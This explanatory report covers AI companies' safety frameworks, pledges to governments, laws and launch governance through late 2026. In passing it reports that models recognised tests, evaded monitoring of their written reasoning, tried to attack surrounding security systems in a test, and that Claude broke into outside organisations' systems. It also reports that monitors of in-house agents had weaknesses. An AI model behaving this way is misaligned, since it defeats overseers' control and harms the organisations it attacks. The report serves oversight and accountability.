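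| OpenAI | A "High" or "Critical" model without sufficient safeguards | Release at High; both at Critical | OpenAI may lower its requirements, under conditions |
| Google DeepMind | A model at a "Critical Capability Level" without adequate safeguards | Both | Google may not adopt some measures if others don't |
| Meta | A "critical" risk that Meta cannot reduce | Both | A similar rival model could lower Meta's risk rating |

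OpenAI set the most detailed conditions for responding to a rival. Its April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI would make most of these judgements itself, but outsiders would at least learn from the announcement that it had used the exception.

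Meta's exception follows from its definition of risk, which depends on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If criminals could already get the same help from a competitor's model, Meta's model would add little and could receive a lower risk rating. Each company could use this reasoning to justify matching the least careful one. Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that some protections do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what the others did.

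The frameworks also differ in the dangers they cover. Meta's has thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons but, according to METR, none for automated AI research. Anthropic's has one for automated research but none for cyberattacks. The company had previously kept cyberattacks under assessment, then left them out of version 3 without explaining why. Williams and Freund guess that it no longer thought them likely to cause a catastrophe. Five months later, Anthropic disclosed Claude's break-ins at three organisations.

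### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's model Astra was the first test of the highest level in the company's safety framework, Critical. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. At this level, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model.

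On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, including isolated testing environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights.

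Over the following weeks, Astra scored 100% on a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because its training data might have contained some of the answers, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with human experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

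OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement. In tests designed to trick Astra into helping with prohibited hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. About one request in 12 got past Astra's own refusals, though OpenAI also has layers of filters and account monitoring. The company built another test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but Astra may have recognised the test.

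OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It had first suspected a Critical rating four weeks before the release and confirmed it two days before.

As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI did what its framework required. It tested the model, restricted development when it suspected that Astra was Critical, added safeguards and only then released it. It is less clear how much of the delay came from the framework. The two-week stop to some training was a response to the Hugging Face attack, which happened before that suspicion arose. The company might have tightened security in August even without a framework.

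The attack also exposed a gap in the framework, which required suitable security during the development of High models but reserved its strictest rules for Critical ones. Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, took no part in the attack, so models without that rating carried it out. The attack showed that a less capable model could be dangerous in a badly secured test.

The word "sufficiently" leaves much to OpenAI's judgment. Its framework sets no minimum refusal rate and no maximum number of successful break-ins, so the company could have released Astra with a refusal rate of 85% or held it back at 95% and claimed to have followed the rules either way.

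### What outside scores can show

The most detailed outside assessment comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores so that others could check them.

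Anthropic came first with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
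| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable, had the lowest top score of any area, with every company below 25%. Most companies use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. They also tend to write that they "may consider" a pause, often without making clear who would decide. An outsider can't use such a framework to predict when the company would stop, or to show afterwards that it should have stopped.

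AI companies score low partly because they are compared with industries like aviation and nuclear power, which developed their methods over decades, while AI companies have had frameworks only since 2023. Still, the gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow established methods from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, although doing so requires no scientific breakthrough.

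The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 call for a six-month pause, grades companies on more than their frameworks in its AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues write that an earlier edition used 33 indicators in six areas, with frameworks only one part. The Summer 2026 edition found that four companies had weakened their promises to stop. Stelling and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so readers may want to check its grades against the companies' texts. A company's old and new promises are public and fairly easy to compare.

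Neither kind of score measures companies' conduct well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not reflect what a company does, and that they mainly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their scores can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is based on a policy it has since completely rewritten.

The events of 2026 also show that a developer's written policy can be a poor guide to what it does. OpenAI restricted Astra under a rule it had written years earlier. Nine months after deleting its promise to pause, Anthropic postponed pre-training, although its policy did not require it to. Someone who had read only the two policies that spring might have expected OpenAI to stop, but would have had little reason to expect the same of Anthropic.

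A good document still makes it easier to catch a company breaking its commitments, and sometimes to punish it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. That is a small penalty for Anthropic, which spent about that much on compute every half hour in the first half of 2026. What counts as a violation is also unclear. Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties, so breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law. Calvin complains that the compliance framework has no binding rules on internal deployment.

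## Joint pledges to governments and whether companies keep them

A company can rewrite its own safety framework at any time. A joint pledge to a government should be harder to drop, because competitors have made the same promise and the government can complain in public. AI companies have signed four major joint pledges since 2023, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all four. None includes a penalty for breaking it, and only the one made at Seoul in May 2024 commits companies to hold back a dangerous model.

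| Pledge | Signatories | Deadline | Promise about pace or spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (July 2023); Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (September 2023); Apple (July 2024) | None | Nothing on pace; support for safety research, with no amount |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai | Safety framework due by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025 | Not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above a threshold; "sufficient resources" for safety |
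| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, with President Trump | None | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia, with six governments and four civil-society groups | None | None |

### What the companies promised

The 2023 promises covered eight areas. Companies promised to have people attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer. The main study of these promises, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments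 to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), points out that nobody had the job of monitoring them. The companies meant to keep them until regulations covered the same issues. The promises remained in effect after Trump repealed President Joe Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term.

At Seoul, companies promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds for them and publish safety frameworks. The full text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits them to "continually invest" in their ability to manage these risks and to assign "sufficient resources" to the work. Neither promise specifies an amount, so each company decides what is enough. Companies also promised to report publicly on how they were keeping the pledge, but they may withhold information if publishing it would increase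 risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

The 2026 accord is much shorter. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and the text runs to 308 words, according to AP. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of controls:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
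2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore pick a lenient auditor, and none of the four layers requires it to share the findings with the government or the public. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. When AP asked how the administration would monitor the companies, the White House did not answer directly. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown that month, but the four layers do not address pace.

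The Paris Call came out of a meeting held by French president Emmanuel Macron. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to publish their models' abilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build ways to shut them down. The shutdown pledge does not slow the training of new models. Signatories will also put non-sensitive test results into a shared public repository, in a standard format, and strengthen early warnings about serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm.

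The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also includes Japan, whose prime minister took part in the meeting. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted.

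### Seoul's promise not to develop or deploy

Under Paragraph IV of the Seoul text, companies will have processes to "further develop and deploy" a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk that low.

The pledge is less strict than it sounds, because the company sets the threshold and does the assessment. Governments contribute to the threshold only "as appropriate". The word "would" also allows a company to keep training a risky model if it expects the safeguards to be ready in time. A company that exceeds a threshold may be able to change that threshold, because the text allows approaches to "evolve" with the science as long as the company explains the change publicly.

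The Seoul pledge has no exception for a careless competitor, yet the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all include such an exception in some form. Anthropic's is the hardest to reconcile with the pledge because it drops any duty to delay when a careless rival is close. Anthropic could reply that it published its reasons, as the pledge requires, and that the pledge lets companies define thresholds using "other relevant risk factors", which might include rivals' actions. The pledge gives nobody authority to judge whether that reply is adequate.

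The Seoul commitments cover development as well as release, but in December 2025 the signatories Amazon, xAI and Naver still had no conditions for halting development.

OpenAI came closest to doing what paragraph IV describes when it restricted internal work with Astra in August 2026, though it did so under its own framework. Within weeks it judged its safeguards sufficient, so it did not reach the extreme case, in which a company has to give up on a model.

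### Who published a framework on time

Nine of the sixteen Seoul signatories had a finished framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before they signed, so those three can't be attributed to the pledge. Naver followed later in 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published in February 2025, days before the summit or as it opened, which suggests that the deadline mattered to them.

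xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which applied to future models that it had not yet begun to develop. It promised a final version within three months and took about six. The other six signatories were IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai. None of them was among the twelve companies with frameworks that METR counted ten months after the deadline. For Inflection this hardly matters, since most of its staff had left for Microsoft before it signed. Mistral and Z.ai were still releasing new models.

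The summit's programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, an article from RUSI, a British defence and security institute. Companies that had published nothing were therefore not questioned about it on stage. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that participating organisations presented their frameworks in hotels around the city instead.

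At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Nearly six months later, three had not provided that access, according to a Politico story cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

The low scores Stelling and colleagues gave suggest that a company could also meet the Seoul deadline with a document that left outsiders few ways to check its decisions.

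### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company earned either one point or none on each indicator. For example, to earn the point for "empowering trust and safety teams", a company had to publicly identify such a team and indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

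The research team gathered blog posts, technical papers, policies and other documents that the companies had released by 31 December 2024, and used an AI search tool to find any they had missed. They excluded leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

Companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI scored 37%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The study gives two scores each for Palantir (37% and 47%) and Scale AI (37% and 40%).

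| Commitment | Average of 16 companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated content | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Sharing information | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 67% |
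| Tackling society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 0% |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The average is 17% if Palantir gets no points, as in the study's text, and 23% if it gets full marks, as in the study's tables. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero. Eight scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which surprised Wang and colleagues because a company that offers a reward normally wants people to know about it.

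The high score for labelling is misleading. Half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and most of those received full marks because the promise did not apply to them. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%.

Some individual indicators are more informative than the averages. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the US government, through agreements that let its AI Safety Institute test their models. Only their red-teaming covered every danger on the White House's list. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their safety teams. That indicator comes closest to measuring whether a company funds safety work, and OpenAI failed it in the year it disbanded its Superalignment team.

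### A measure of disclosure

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose this would score zero, the same as one that left them unprotected. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so staying silent did not breach them. Some secrecy about weights is sensible, because a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. But at least one company satisfied each indicator for weights, so others could probably disclose more without much danger.

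Some scores may also be too high. The researchers gave credit based on companies' own descriptions of their practices and had no way to inspect the practices themselves. They also awarded points for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum to share information simply because they belonged to a consortium that the US government had set up.

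The scores also cannot show whether the White House pledge changed the companies' behaviour, because the study has no comparison with what they would have done anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's usual practices were already closer to the promises. The leading companies may mostly have promised work they had already begun.

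Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be precise, fit each company's role in the industry, and require public evidence, such as a report six months after signing. The 2026 accord does poorly by these standards. It sets the same four layers for Nvidia, whose main business is chips, as for OpenAI, and it leaves words like "robust" undefined. The outside audit improves on the 2023 pledges, although the public may never see the results. If the signatories build the Paris Call's repository, it would help more with disclosure.

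### When a broken promise is against the law

In the United States, a voluntary promise can have legal force because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. To do so, it must show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its own privacy promises. The settlement included no fine, but it put Facebook under a legal order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

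The accord suits such a case fairly well, because its signatories presented the four layers as a reason for customers and the public to have confidence in their technology. A case would be easy to make against a company that advertised its signature and never hired an auditor. A case over Seoul's "sufficient resources" would be much harder, because nobody can say what amount would have made the statement true. A promise to stop is also hard to enforce this way, because consumer law would punish a company for misleading people but would not oblige it to keep the promise forever. The company can withdraw the promise openly before it has to act on it, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

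AP reported that soon after the accord, the FTC announced an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", which is supposed to keep the United States dominant in AI. That may make him reluctant to bring a case that slows an American company. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws.

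The federal government has also held back models without using any of these pledges. In June 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute. Later that month the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Altman told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer. Hashim argued in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that this amounts to a licensing regime. Hashim thought the government was right to act but criticised the lack of defined standards.

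In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most capable models before release, and kept it confidential. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), campaigners asked Trump to publish the framework. Officials who can block a release have more power over a company's timing than any of the four pledges, but outsiders can't check whether companies follow a confidential framework.

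### Laws that use safety frameworks

Three sets of rules now turn the Seoul idea of a published framework into something closer to a legal duty.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Role of the framework | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish one and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
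| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025; the European Commission has had power to fine companies under the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Signatories must write one, follow it and report to the Commission on each model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

SB 53 applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their frameworks. The ban on false statements serves some of the same purposes as consumer law, but doesn't require proof that a customer would have cared. Developers still write their own frameworks and may revise them if they publish the new version with their reasons.

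New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's. The final act still sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, at 72 hours. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state AI rules. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but the administration can challenge them in court.

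The EU code is voluntary, and signing it gives companies a straightforward way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that refuse, as Meta did, must show compliance by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

None of the three limits how fast a company can train its next model, and legal speed limits have only been proposed. The EU code comes closest to a limit, because signatories promise to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is similar to Seoul's paragraph IV, except that a regulator can question the company's judgement. The company still defines "acceptable" first, and the rule causes no delay if its safeguards are ready on time.

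### Whether pledges lead to laws or replace them

Supporters of voluntary pledges can trace the laws of 2026 fairly directly to the White House pledges of 2023. The Seoul text repeated the White House promises as "current best practices" and added safety frameworks. Legislators then had working examples to copy, and companies that already had a framework had less reason to fight a law requiring one. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who leads the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the Seoul pledge and expected other regulatory measures to accompany it. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's June 2026 proposal to build a federal framework out of recent and pending state laws. Even the 2026 accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

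Critics think companies sign pledges, and governments accept them, because pledges are easier than laws. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the FTC who now helps run the AI Now Institute, told AP that self-regulation had consistently "failed to work". She added that the accord lacks the specific guidelines on tests and transparency reports that Biden's commitments had. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law". The Canadian law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau did not object to the contents of the Paris Call, but told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The same complaint followed the 2025 Paris summit. Olson argued in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe* that the summit should have turned the Bletchley and Seoul promises into requirements.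 Governments instead produced a 799-word statement that was mostly about economic opportunity.

The critics have the better case on the 2026 accord. Trump signed it after companies had asked to go slower, but he insisted that they should police themselves. The accord therefore let the White House show it had acted without making a new rule. The earlier pledges fared better because legislators in California, New York and the EU already wanted to regulate. Such legislators can use a pledge as a draft, but a government that doesn't want to regulate can use it as an excuse to wait.

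California and New York wrote into law the commitment companies made at Seoul to publish a safety framework. They left out the companies' promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks could not be kept below a set threshold. The states adopted the part that burdened companies least, and New York removed a ban on dangerous releases that its legislature had already passed. To put the Seoul promise into law, a state would have to decide who sets the threshold, a decision the companies had kept for themselves.

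## Who can stop a model, and who checks

At the leading developers, a few senior executives make the final decision on whether to launch a model. Staff test it and advisers make recommendations, but the executives can usually decide against them. A board can overrule the executives if it learns of a problem in time. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outsiders watch from inside the company.

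### How a launch decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI has described its steps in the most detail. Under its April 2025 framework, testers report on whether a model has reached a capability threshold. If it has, staff also report on the safeguards and how well they work. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees appointed by the company's leaders. The group can ask for more evidence before making a recommendation.

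The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides. That person can reject the group's advice and accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards. The leaders can also decide without the group, so advisers can't delay a launch by refusing to finish their work.

Only the board can overrule OpenAI's leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could halt a model's release even if the company's Preparedness Framework would allow it.

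Committee member Paul Christiano thinks AI developers should probably slow down now. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. These are his personal views, not the board's, and one member presumably can't halt a release alone.

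The launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 shows how much of the process outsiders can see. OpenAI's testers found that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It was also OpenAI's first released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. The testers also found that users could more easily talk the model out of its refusals, so OpenAI adjusted the refusals. The company applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet and released the model.

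The public therefore learned the test results and the decision. OpenAI does not normally publish the advisory group's full advice or any dissent, so outsiders can't tell how often the company's leaders go against that advice.

OpenAI moved its safety teams into its research organisation in 2026. This probably gives testers a better view of training, where many problems begin. It may also put them under executives whose main job is to make models more capable. Staff warnings can still stop a launch. In September, they led OpenAI to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

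### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on risk assessments. The officer was formerly Kaplan, but by November 2026 it was Sam McCandlish, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish, like Kaplan, is a founder, so the officer who is supposed to enforce the safety policy still has a large personal stake in the company's success.

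Major advances in capability need approval from more people. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each veto such an advance. But he sees the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 to elect a majority of the company's board. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so they would lose no money if it delayed a model. Their power is indirect, except when a Risk Report needs their approval. Otherwise, they would have to elect new directors, who could then replace the chief executive, which would take far longer than most launch decisions. Anthropic's original rules allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

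Google DeepMind has published less about who decides. Its framework leaves the approval of a dangerous model to the "appropriate" corporate governance body. The company has named several internal councils that could do this, including an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder. It does not appear to have published a rule letting a council block a launch over the objections of DeepMind's chief executive or Alphabet.

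| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Safety Advisory Group | Authors of the Risk Report and colleagues who criticise it | Internal safety councils |
| Final decision | Chief executive or someone the chief executive names | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate" governance body |
| Power to overrule | Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Board, with a Trust that can elect most directors | Alphabet's management and board |
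| Can executives override advice? | Yes, explicitly | Yes, except where the board and Trust must approve | Not clear from published rules |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to stop a particular release, while Anthropic's trustees have more influence over who runs the company. Both groups depend on what executives and their staff tell them, which is one reason to place outsiders inside the companies.

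### What embedded evaluators may see

Amodei made Anthropic's promise in an essay on 12 September 2026. Embedded evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment. Amodei wanted them to look at "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models, and called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

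That month Altman also backed giving evaluators employee-like access. In October an OpenAI spokesperson told AP that the company was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts. In response to the same inquiry, Google pointed to a post in which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the company did appropriate testing. All three companies had signed the White House accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator but does not require employee-like access.

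Anthropic's handling of its own incidents shows why someone else should report them. After Claude broke into other organisations' systems, the company told Congress in a letter that the main cause was a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. It later backed away from that explanation. When Nathan Calvin criticised the letter, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, according to thezvi.

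It took a month to turn the promise into specific terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that during the talks, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible towards the end. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

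Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Evaluator named so far | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Intermediate | None | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Employee-like | METR | Close to that of a risk assessment team | Similar to the intermediate level |

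Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

The limit on architecture could matter a great deal because a model's design affects how much of its reasoning appears in words people can read. If a design change by Anthropic hid more of the reasoning, evaluators might see the monitoring results get worse without being able to find out why.

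### Who pays the evaluators, and how independent they are

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them. METR says that by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can keep operating even if it loses the goodwill of any one company. It can't easily do without access, though, because a review of Anthropic's internal safety practices requires Anthropic's cooperation.

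Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, and lists financial or operational dependence as another problem. Anthropic is working with Accenture, a consulting firm that agreed in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Accenture may test models well, but it makes money when customers adopt them.

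Some critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify some METR staff from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

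Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms. METR's right to publish without permission addresses part of the complaint, because Anthropic would now find it harder to bury a damaging finding. But it doesn't give METR the authority of a bank supervisor, who works for a government that can fine a bank or restrict its business. METR can only embarrass Anthropic. Six evaluators also have to keep track of about 5,300 employees, or almost 900 each.

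thezvi welcomed the promise but concluded that the companies were not delivering full employee-like access. He attributes this mainly to intellectual property, which even a well-meaning company wants to protect. Companies do have something to fear. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in one of which attackers stole a key for using public models, although it believes that no sensitive information leaked.

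The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed its own standards, under which developers would let evaluators interview staff in private, publish assessments promptly, and disclose where access was limited or findings redacted. Private interviews would help most with questions evaluators can't answer from documents, such as whether managers discourage staff from objecting.

METR had already done useful work with less access. One of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its in-house agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported similar results from OpenAI, where one of its employees had worked with someone from Redwood Research. A company can act on such findings more easily than on a general opinion about risk, because it can fix each weakness and invite the testers to try again.

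### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, 186 pages long, in August 2026. It raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed that a gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

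Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, then checked the chapter on misalignment. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called the review relatively lightweight. A year earlier, METR had seen more, including redacted and unredacted drafts and other material, for its first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

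Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They reached this view mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to align the models.

This difference affects how long the reassurance lasts. If good monitoring kept the risk low, Anthropic could hope to keep it low by monitoring the next model too. But if the models are safe because they lack certain abilities, each improvement makes them less safe. The review does not cover the stronger models Anthropic released in November.

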